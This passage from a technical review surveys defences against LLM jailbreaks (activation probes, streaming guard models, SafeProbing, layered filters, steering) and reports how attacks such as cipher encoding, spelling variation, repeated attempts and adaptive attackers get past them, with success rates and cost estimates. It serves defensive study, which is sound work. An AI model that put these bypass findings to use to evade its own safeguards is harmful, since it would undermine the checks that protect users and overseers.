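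The probe's false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, since nearly all production traffic is harmless. That is far below the 1% common in research on probes. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

### Probes that react to vocabulary

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that streaming probes still rely too much on a few alarming words. Their training method takes the mean score of every stretch of 16 tokens and averages the eight highest means. This is meant to teach the probe to give high scores to several stretches of a harmful example, and low scores to even the most suspicious eight in a harmless one. An extra penalty discourages uneven scores only in harmless conversations, because a harmful one may contain separate passages of real evidence.

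The eight stretches can overlap almost completely, since neighbouring ones share 15 of their 16 tokens. A single extreme token could therefore raise all eight, so the method doesn't require eight separate pieces of evidence. It may help mainly by making the probe learn from more of the text.

In their study, He and colleagues scored probes on how well they detect harm at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with 100 as the best possible score. On biology tests with Llama 3.1 8B, their new probe scored 82.2, compared with 65.4 for a probe trained by Cunningham and colleagues' method. A fine-tuned language model scored 82.4 but added about 90 million parameters, compared with 262,000 for the new probe. On more general high-stakes conversations, the new probe scored 66.5 and the fine-tuned model scored 74.0.

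A probe's score depends heavily on the harmless examples used to test it. When these were everyday chats, the new probe scored 96.0 and one modelled on Google's Gemini probes scored 93.4. On a set of biology conversations, some harmful and some legitimate, the scores were 68.3 and 19.6. A probe that does well on everyday chats can therefore still flag legitimate biology conversations. Even the new probe raised false alarms about a computer game in which the player spreads a disease.

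The researchers also encoded users' messages with five ciphers. When the model couldn't read the cipher, all the probes did little better than guessing, but then the model couldn't give a useful answer either. After the researchers taught the model each cipher, the same probe, without retraining, separated harmful from harmless conversations almost as well as in plain text. A text classifier that didn't know the cipher wouldn't have this advantage. He and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the probe.

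### SafeProbing: testing for a disclaimer

Models that have given in to a jailbreak sometimes end a harmful answer with a warning that the content is illegal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, use this habit for a defence called SafeProbing. At randomly chosen points, the software takes a copy of the unfinished answer, adds "Note that this is", and measures how readily a model would continue with "illegal and unethical". If d₁ to d_n are the tokens of that continuation, the measure is

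L = −(1/n) Σ log p(dᵢ | prompt, answer so far, "Note that this is", d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

L is low when the disclaimer fits. The system halts if L falls below 2 at any check. An L of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. A lightly fine-tuned version of the model runs the checks while the original writes the answer, so harmless answers that pass the checks are unchanged.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a guide to identity theft. L was 4.37 after the introduction, 0.16 once the harmful details began, and 5.29 after a closing remark about prevention. A single check at the end would have missed the harmful details. The table gives attack success rates on the same model, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of attack strategies, and DRA disguises a request that the model then reconstructs.

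| Checks | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 79.6% | 94.4% |
| End of the answer only | 71.2% | 66.9% | 38.5% |
| 5% of tokens | 6.9% | 18.5% | 6.7% |
| 20% of tokens | 4.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |

The timing of the check mattered less on Mistral 7B, where checking only at the end already cut ReNeLLM's success rate from 99.2% to 24.4%.

With checks at 20% of tokens, SafeProbing also lowered AutoDAN's success rate on Qwen from 86.0% to 2.9% and PAIR's from 51.0% to 9.4%. Zhao and colleagues had developed the PAIR prompts on another model, so the prompts weren't adapted to the defence. DRA was harder to stop on other models. In a smaller test, it still succeeded on 25% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 31% to Qwen3-8B and 39% to GLM-4-9B.

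SafeProbing halted answers to 18 (about 7%) of XSTest's 250 harmless questions on Qwen and 11 (about 4%) on Mistral. Answers took 48% longer with checks at 20% of tokens and 12% longer with checks at 5%, so the lower setting looks like the better trade-off.

The results for ReNeLLM and DRA support monitoring answers when an attack hides its request. Monitoring should also work against prefilling, since an attacker who writes the first words of an answer can't prevent checks on the words that follow. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test prefilling, and Mitra's results can't serve as evidence because they were withdrawn. A prefill can also influence a probe's later readings, so a separate text classifier may be safer against this attack.

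### Qwen3Guard and the first unsafe token

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a guard model with public weights that labels every new token as safe, controversial or unsafe. To train it, the Qwen Team needed to know where each harmful answer first becomes harmful. Their *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-part test:

1. Cut the answer off after a given token and have several models continue it many times.
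2. If at least about 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial, ask another model whether the text up to that token is already unsafe by itself.

The harmful label applies to the first token that meets both conditions and to every token after it. The second condition is needed because models may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.

In use, the guard flags an answer only after it labels two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial. In about 86% of 813 harmful answers, the first flag fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked. Detection was slower when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The guard caught 66.8% of those cases within 128 tokens.

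The streaming version, which judges an answer before it is finished, scored only about two points lower than the version that reads complete answers, on a 100-point measure that combines missed harm and false alarms. It also needs much less computation than repeatedly submitting the unfinished answer to an ordinary guard model, which rereads the answer from the start at each check. For an answer of 1,024 tokens checked every 32 tokens, the ordinary guard would process 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 blocks of 32 tokens, while a streaming guard processes 32.

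The company using the guard can decide whether to treat "controversial" cases as unsafe. Doing so raised the 4-billion-parameter version's score on one set of prompts from 75.5 to 85.9 but lowered it on another from 81.2 to 70.0, because the people who labelled the two sets had different standards. These scores don't measure detection rates for particular jailbreaks, so they are poor evidence of how the guard handles attacks such as ReNeLLM or Crescendo.

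### What gets through

Stopping an answer partway doesn't remove text the user has already read. One outside tester seemed to have broken Anthropic's first system completely, until the team discovered that a software fault had released up to 128 tokens after the classifier's flag. Many tests don't count this kind of leak. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the classifier flags the exchange at any point, and note that this may understate attack success. *NExT-Guard* (2026) likewise counts an answer as unsafe whenever a guard triggers, however late.

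A service can hold back the newest tokens until the monitor has scored some of the text that follows. At 50 tokens a second, holding back 128 tokens would delay the answer by about 2.6 seconds. SafeProbing's random checks can also miss text. If it checks each token with a 5% probability, any given run of 60 tokens has a 4.6% chance of going unchecked, and 60 tokens may be enough for a short harmful answer.

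StreamGuard, from *Predict, Don't React* (2026), estimates from an unfinished answer how risky the rest is likely to be, so it could stop the answer before the most harmful part. But an answer that seems harmful at first may still turn into a refusal or a warning, and a monitor that relies on forecasts can stop those too.

Encoded answers remain difficult for any monitor that can't decode them. An exchange classifier helps when the prompt contains the key, but the attacker may have set up the code earlier, or in a form the classifier doesn't recognise. The cipher results for probes are encouraging but only indirect evidence about encoded answers, because the test was designed to hide users' messages.

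A monitor that checks each answer separately can miss harm spread over several answers, because each answer may be acceptable by itself. Giving the monitor the whole conversation helps only if the attacker stays in one conversation and the monitor can recognise the pattern. The guards tested against X-Teaming mostly failed to recognise it.

Some text is harmful only in context. Almost the same instructions for extracting a protein could serve ordinary laboratory work or help make a toxin. This is why some of Anthropic's testers succeeded by rewording their questions, and why a stricter threshold mostly inconveniences legitimate researchers.

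### Safeguards in use in late 2026

Anthropic measured the flag rate of its probe-and-classifier system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The company has since extended classifiers well beyond weapons questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks, it has a wider safety margin for them, so its classifiers also block some harmless work. They still cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted users. This is one way to serve security researchers without loosening the safeguards for everyone.

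Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. For the earlier Fable 5, Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers only the technique that led to US export controls on the models, so it provides little evidence about other attacks.

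OpenAI also used two stages in 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier picked out conversations about high-risk subjects such as biology, and a second classifier that needed more compute then examined them. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of harm instead of a subject, so it can let most ordinary biology questions through without a second check. But it can also miss a well-disguised attack that a subject filter would send to the second stage.

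Since June 2026, Anthropic has also run a check after each answer, too late to halt it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the check in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. The system adds a short instruction telling the model to assess the conversation for harm and give it a priority for human review. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would be a serious problem for a system that halts answers, but it matters less when a flag only marks a conversation for further review. Zhang and colleagues say that the check has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

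## Combining defences

A service can run several defences at once, such as a guard model that checks the prompt and a probe that runs while the model answers. Each extra layer adds protection to the extent that it catches attacks the others miss.

### When two checks miss the same attacks

If a prompt check and an answer check miss attacks independently, the share of attacks that gets past both is the product of the shares each one misses. Two checks that each miss 20% would then let through 4%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 20% still get through.

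Llama Guard's results against CodeChameleon on GPT-4 Turbo fall between these extremes. Xin and colleagues report that it flagged 39% of the prompts and 77% of the answers. If the two checks missed attacks independently, 14% would pass both (0.61 × 0.23), but the reported rate is 21%. The answer check alone would have let 23% through, so the prompt check stopped only about two percentage points more. For DrAttack on the same model, the same calculation predicts 19%, which matches the reported rate, so how much the two checks' misses overlap depends on the attack.

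Some of the overlap for CodeChameleon may be harmless. If GPT-4 Turbo couldn't unscramble a request, it may have written a harmless answer that the guard was right to pass. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by examining only attacks that got harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model. Llama Guard 4 missed 40.8% of these attacks when it checked the prompts, and checking the answers caught only 13.7% of those missed. About 35% of the successful attacks therefore got past both checks.

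Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two checks on the same input:

share that passes both = m₁m₂ + ρ √( m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. The CodeChameleon figures give a ρ of about 0.34.

Misses can be correlated simply because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of easy attacks and 50% of hard ones, and half of the attacks are hard. Each check misses 30% overall, so 9% of attacks would pass both if the misses were independent overall. If the misses are instead independent within the easy group and within the hard group, 1% of easy attacks and 25% of hard ones pass both, an average of 13%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 71% of the average correlation between the failures of six defences disappeared when they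 accounted for how easily each request succeeded without a defence.

Checks that work in different ways may miss fewer of the same attacks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on actions that AI agents might take, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. Both missed 5.2% of the actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of fixed text rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

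Yang's study didn't involve jailbreaks or an attacker who adapts, so it is only indirect evidence here. The rules also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for, which limits their value there even if they fail independently of the other checks.

### How false positives add up

If any layer can block a request, a harmless request gets through only when every layer clears it. With independent errors and false positive rates f₁ to f_k, the combined rate is

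1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_k)

In Xin and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's moderation filter, Llama Guard and o3 flagged 5%, 6% and 14% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. If each flagged requests independently, together they would flag 1 − 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.86 = 23%. The true rate could range from 14%, if the flags overlap as much as possible, to 25%, if they never overlap. Overlap therefore reduces the number of harmless requests flagged, but it also makes extra layers less useful against attacks.

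The formula assumes that each defence behaves the same in combination as it does alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven defences on Vicuna-7B: a perplexity filter, a check for odd tokens, two probes, a guard model, a safety prompt and a vote over altered copies of the prompt, as in SmoothLLM. Of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one defence when each ran alone. The full combination refused those 60 and another 23. The safety prompt and the altered copies both change what the model receives, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

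Vicuna refused only 8 of these requests without any defence. The requests were harmless counterparts of harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, but a refusal rate of 83% is still very high.

Testing the defences separately also overestimated the protection from combining them. The researchers used a genetic search similar to AutoDAN, adapted to each defence. The guard model alone reduced attack success from 74% to 3%, so they also tested the other six defences without it. For 47% of requests, attacks succeeded against each of the six separately, which suggests that the success rate against all six combined would be 47%. The measured rate was 57%, compared with 65% against the most effective of the six alone.

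### Hardening the prompt and reviewing the answer

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested a simpler combination that needs no training or access to activations:

1. **Prompt hardening.** Software applies spotlighting to the user's message, using delimiters, and adds a self-reminder after it.
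2. **Answer review.** The same model reads its answer in a new context, without the conversation, and judges whether it is harmful. If it is, the software replaces it with a refusal.

Reviewing the answer in a new context keeps the attacker's prompt away from the reviewer. An attacker can still try to get an answer in a form the reviewer won't recognise as harmful.

The researchers attacked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. They first used one fixed prompt per request, then gave another language model up to ten attempts, as in PAIR. A classifier judged whether each attack succeeded. The last column for each model gives the false positive rate on XSTest's 250 harmless questions.

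| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Qwen, false positives | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts | Llama, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Both steps | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

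The combination had the lowest attack success rate in every test, but attackers still got past it within ten attempts on almost half of the requests to Qwen. On Llama, its small advantage over the self-reminder after ten attempts could be due to chance. Spotlighting helped on both models, which is surprising because it is meant for text from third parties.

To measure the effects of prompt hardening and the review separately, Bayoumi and colleagues also judged the answers that the review had blocked. With prompt hardening alone, the fixed prompts would have succeeded 18.3% of the time on Qwen and 6.0% on Llama. Adding the reminder to spotlighting therefore lowered the success rate on Qwen by only two percentage points, while the review lowered it by almost nine. On Llama, the review lowered the rate by only two points because fewer attacks were left to stop.

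Prompt hardening caused most of the false positives. Reviewing answers caused only 16 of the 49 on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Reviewing answers without hardening the prompt might be a better trade-off, but Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test this.

They argue that the combination still separates safe requests from unsafe ones, because refusals of XSTest's 200 unsafe questions hardly changed, rising from 88.5% to 90.0% on Qwen and from 96.5% to 98.0% on Llama. But refusals of harmless questions rose by 10 points on Qwen and 17.6 on Llama, so the combination made the two groups harder to separate on this test. Both models already refused most of the unsafe questions without it, so XSTest may miss some of the benefit.

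Attacks succeed more often within ten attempts, seemingly mostly because the attacker has more tries. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, the combination let through 11 with fixed prompts, 41 when the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed, and 48 when the attacker could read the replies. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, about 64% of requests would succeed within ten attempts. The measured 45.0% is lower, probably because some requests are much harder than others.

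### Running every layer or using a gate

A service can save computing power by running a compute-intensive check on only some requests. The effect on security depends on which requests skip that check. Suppose that a lightweight check detects 80% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless requests, a compute-intensive one detects 90% and flags 1%, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests sent to the costly check |
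|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks always run, and either can block | 98% | 3% | 100% |
| The cheap check blocks what it flags and sends the rest on | 98% | 3% | 98% |
| The cheap check sends on only what it flags, and the costly check decides | 72% | 0.02% | 2% |

The second arrangement loses no protection but saves little, because most traffic is harmless. GuardrailAgent, which handles prompts this way, first compares a prompt with known jailbreaks and blocks close matches, then has a language model compare the rest with descriptions of attack methods. It also compares answers with known harmful ones. When the answer check catches an attack that the prompt checks missed, it adds the attack's prompt to the collection of known jailbreaks.

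On ChatGLM3-6B, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreak attempts, while Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0%. GuardrailAgent also wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Checking a prompt took GuardrailAgent 6.8 seconds on average, which would be a long wait in a chat. Learning from its own mistakes worked best on attacks built from fixed templates and much less well on PAIR and TAP, whose prompts vary more.

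In the third arrangement, the first check is a gate that sends only the traffic it flags to a second check, which takes more compute. Anthropic's probe and classifier work this way when they monitor answers. The gate's threshold can be low because the second check clears most false alarms. If the gate in the example detected 95% of attacks and flagged 10% of harmless requests, the system would block 85.5% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless requests. The second check would run on about a tenth of traffic.

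#### A gate that left the wrong requests unprotected

To reduce false positives, an earlier version of Bayoumi and colleagues' defence applied paraphrasing and spotlighting only to prompts that a classifier flagged. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests (39%), and these produced 73% of the successful attacks. A cleared request was therefore about four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one.

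The missing protection explains part of this difference. The classifier may also have cleared the requests that the model was worst at recognising as harmful. A gate like this removes protection where refusal training is already weakest. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped the gate and applied the final defence to every request, which meant accepting more false positives. The hardening in the final defence takes almost no computing power, so skipping it for some requests would save little.

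#### Different layers for different attacks

A defence that works against only one kind of attack can still be worth running if it takes little compute and rarely blocks harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their perplexity filter blocked every request with a gibberish suffix but none of 100 fluent attacks. One of the probes blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but also none of the fluent attacks. The guard model blocked at least 96% of each of these three kinds of request, which left at most 4% of each for the other defences to catch.

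However, the guard model did worse when another language model rewrote the requests. This attack succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the genetic search, even though it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. Relying on the layer that did best against one attack is therefore risky. More layers help only if one of them catches these rewritten requests, and the perplexity filter and the probes mostly missed them.

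A system can also choose its defence after identifying the attack. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes one that stores rules for each attack method and applies those that seem relevant. It had the lowest attack success rates in the paper's comparison, and its advantage was largest against CodeChameleon and ReNeLLM. It needed about three times as many model calls as an undefended model and took 43% longer.

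Scores on general knowledge and maths tests stayed within about two points of the undefended model's, but these tests don't measure over-refusal. If the step that selects the rules mistakes a new attack for an ordinary request, the system may not apply the rules that would have stopped it.

### Steering combined with monitoring

Steering can make a harmful answer less likely, and a monitor can stop the answer if steering fails. Mitra proposed such a combination, but its results are among those withdrawn. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides usable results for a system with both parts.

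TRACE uses a list of 800 recurring activation patterns. At each new token, it finds the pattern closest to the model's current activation. If that pattern appears more often than average in harmful answers, TRACE turns the activation towards a similar pattern associated with safe answers. A separate detector reads the activations and patterns and gives each token a risk q. The total risk after t tokens is

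R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_t)

R can only rise as the answer gets longer, and the system can halt the answer when it passes a threshold.

The table shows the effect of steering on requests from the WildGuard dataset. In each cell, the first figure is the attack success rate on requests that originally got a harmful answer. The second is the refusal rate on requests that originally got a safe answer.

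| Steering | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | InternLM3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87%, 25% | 85%, 31% | 84%, 23% |
| Fixed steering | 0%, 97% | 0%, 93% | 0%, 100% |
| CAST | 28%, 49% | 71%, 43% | 30%, 47% |
| TRACE | 31%, 25% | 59%, 31% | 44%, 23% |

TRACE reduced harmful answers with almost no increase in refusals. CAST stopped slightly more attacks than TRACE on Qwen and clearly more on InternLM, but it caused many more refusals. Some of those refusals may have been appropriate, because a harmful request can also get a safe answer. Garg and colleagues built their own versions of the other methods, which may not have been as well tuned as TRACE. The table also doesn't separate attack families, so it doesn't show whether TRACE works better on role-play or on encoded requests.

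Garg and colleagues report the detector's results separately, on InternLM's original answers, where it caught 87% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 8.1%. If steering and detection failed independently, about 6% of the attacks (0.44 × 0.13) would get past both. The real figure is probably higher, because both parts rely on the same patterns. A harmful answer that matches only patterns associated with safe answers would get no steering and might also get past the detector. The researchers trained the detector on unsteered answers, so it may also be less accurate once steering has changed the activations.

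TRACE steers the model without requiring the detector's risk to pass a threshold, but other 2026 designs make the intervention depend on a monitor. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes one that checks each step of a model's reasoning and inserts a short phrase, such as "think safely", when a step seems unsafe. This steers the model with text instead of changing its activations.

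*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) steers the model's activations more strongly when the measured risk is higher, and masks risky tokens again so the model can replace them. Replacing tokens this way suits diffusion language models because they fill in a block of text over several passes. An ordinary language model writes one token after another, so the system would have to delete part of the answer and have the model rewrite it.

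## Results when the attacker can adapt or try again

Most of the results so far come from fixed sets of attacks that researchers prepared without regard to the defence. A real attacker can choose the attack that a defence handles worst, such as X-Teaming against the guard models tested on Vicuna-13B. They can also try again after a refusal or tune an attack to the defence.

### Repeated attempts

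If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A defence that stops 98% of attempts (p = 2%) would therefore have about a 64% chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts. An attacker would need 35 attempts for an even chance of success.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some requests are harder than others. If attempts succeeded 4% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half, the average would still be 2%, but only about 44% of requests would get a harmful answer within 50 attempts. Repeating the same text also doesn't get it past a filter that always classifies it the same way.

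Attempts also depend on earlier ones because attackers learn. An attacker who reads the refusals can write a better prompt, which is one reason Bayoumi and colleagues' combined defence did worse over ten attempts than against fixed prompts. Early failures can also make later attempts harder, because the provider can react. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

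#### One hundred tries against a guard model

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with a guard model checking the prompts. One attack paraphrased the request each time, another changed its spelling at random, as in Best-of-N, and a third sent the same code-formatted prompt every time. Software standardised capitals and spacing before WildGuard checked the prompts, while Llama Guard 3 checked them unchanged.

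| Guard and attack | Single prompts that passed | Requests with at least one pass | Requests that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, paraphrases | 10.6% | 67 | 26 |
| WildGuard, spelling changes | 44.7% | 93 | 78 |
| WildGuard, same code prompt | 60.0% | 60 | 58 |
| Llama Guard 3, paraphrases | 30.6% | 86 | 52 |
| Llama Guard 3, spelling changes | 2.6% | 53 | 16 |
| Llama Guard 3, same code prompt | 13.2% | 14 | 13 |

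WildGuard blocked almost nine in ten paraphrases, but for 67 of the 100 requests at least one paraphrase got through. If the paraphrases had passed independently of one another, this would have happened for nearly all 100. With the code prompt, by contrast, WildGuard passed 60.0% of single attempts and 60 of the 100 requests over repeated attempts, so repetition produced no extra passes. Repetition could still help the attacker once a prompt has passed WildGuard, because the model's answer to the same prompt varies.

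Spelling changes worked much better than paraphrases against WildGuard but much worse against Llama Guard 3, so a defender who tested only one kind of variation could pick the wrong guard.

A defence that stops almost every attempt can still fail when the attacker keeps trying. SAGE, a defence that prompts the model to assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of the code-formatted attempts on Gemma 2 9B, while Llama Guard 3 stopped 95.6%. But after 100 attempts at each request, the attack had succeeded on 12 requests with SAGE and 10 with Llama Guard 3.

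SAGE's assessment is part of the model's randomly sampled answer, so every attempt gets a new assessment. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the random sampling, the number of requests that succeeded against SAGE fell from 12 to 0, while the number that succeeded against Llama Guard 3 fell only from 10 to 9. They recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict for the same input, though they didn't measure how many harmless requests such a check would block.

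Some of these successes were minor. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack got past SAGE on 67 requests within 100 attempts, but only 24 of those requests got answers with practically useful details.

### Attacks tuned to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences against attackers who knew how they worked and had plenty of computing power. Developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

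Only two of the 12 results concern jailbreaks, and the other ten concern prompt injection, where the commands come from a third party. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

| Kind of defence | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | RPO, 98% | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit breakers, 100% | StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
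| Separate filters | None tested | Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | None tested | Data Sentinel, above 80%; MELON, 95% |

RPO uses a gradient search to find a safety instruction, which it adds to the prompt. The researchers trained a language model to write attacks against RPO and circuit breakers. In each session, this attacker received the method section of the defence's paper, sent a prompt, saw the reply and a score, and revised the prompt over five rounds. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each request and used the scores to train the attacker further.

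The score combined a harm classifier's output with the probability that the target model would write a given harmful text. The attacker therefore had access to the target's output probabilities, which a hosted service can withhold. When attacking a filter, the attacker could also see its confidence score. These advantages make the tests stricter than many real attacks, but a defence that relies on hiding such information is weaker if that information leaks.

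Human attackers did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 people took part in a prompt-injection contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they defeated every challenge. Automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of the challenges.

The researchers caution that their figures can't be used to rank the defences. They used different test sets for different defences and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one, so PIGuard's 71% isn't evidence that it would stop more jailbreaks than circuit breakers. The results for spotlighting and Prompt Guard aren't direct evidence about jailbreaks either. The study didn't test activation steering, probes or monitors that halt an answer partway, but Derya and Sunar's defeat of JBShield shows that defences that rely on activations can fail in the same way.

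Combining filters doesn't necessarily stop an attacker who can adapt. *Model Evaluation*, a page from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes STACK, an attack that gets past a system's defences one layer at a time. On requests about catastrophic harm, STACK succeeded 71% of the time against a layered system that conventional attacks never got past.

Adapting can also weaken an attack. Chang and colleagues had a language model replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts for up to 20 rounds, or until GuardrailAgent's comparison with known jailbreaks no longer detected them. This worked for 232 prompts (16.1%), but the reworded set produced fewer harmful answers than the original set, which had succeeded 4.9% of the time. The rewording may have removed what made some of the jailbreaks work. This attacker tried only to make the prompts look unfamiliar, and a stronger one would also check that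 each new version still got a harmful answer.

### The cost of a jailbreak

If determined attackers can defeat almost any defence, the success rate against an unlimited attacker says little about which defence is better. An alternative is to measure how much an attack costs. If each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, the average cost of a first success is

c / p

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker spends c/p on average to get one success. At 10 cents an attempt and a success rate of one in 1,000, that is $100. When N attempts all fail, p is probably below about 3/N (with 95% confidence), so the average cost of a success is probably above cN/3, a third of the money spent on the test. A test with no successes can therefore support a minimum estimate of that cost, but only for attacks like those it tried.

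The effort an attack takes can also be measured in an expert's time or, as in *Risk Under Pressure*, in the amount of computation. These measures can give different results, since an attack that takes a specialist several hours may need very little computing power.

#### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published prices for jailbreaking four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that automatically breaks known jailbreaks into parts and recombines them. The researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and related threats, looking for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

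| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

The large gap is better evidence than the exact prices. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so the $14,000 figure doesn't cover everything an attacker might try. The prices apply to the models as they stood in July, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

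These results are some evidence about whether strong defences are possible. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* introduces Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, as having been pessimistic until recently about building effective defences against misuse. The leaderboard tests whole systems, so it can't show which safeguard made the difference.

#### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the first system, using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack for the second. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

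Protection varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies often build extra monitoring for one subject, which leaves others easier to attack. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to block without inconveniencing ordinary users.

More capable models don't seem to be much safer by default. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). It attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their defences.

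Later tests also found that safeguards had improved but still did not give full protection. The institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

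The security website Penligent reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-release testing, some of them within hours. FAR.AI's failure to find one in GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with this, because OpenAI had blocked the specific attacks the institute reported and FAR.AI's toolkit represents a less skilled attacker.

The institute's experts may also have had help that an ordinary attacker lacks. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them prototypes, models with some safeguards removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also turned off parts of the system so that they could test other parts separately. The hours they spent are best treated as the time a well-informed specialist needs.

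Developers can spend far more than most attackers on searching for weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* safety documentation reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Even at $1 per GPU-hour, that would cost 50 times as much as FAR.AI's $14,000.

OpenAI has since reported in *Path to Astra* that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's own refusals have improved a lot, but a company's results on its own tests are weak evidence of how the model handles attacks tailored to it.

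### What real attackers write

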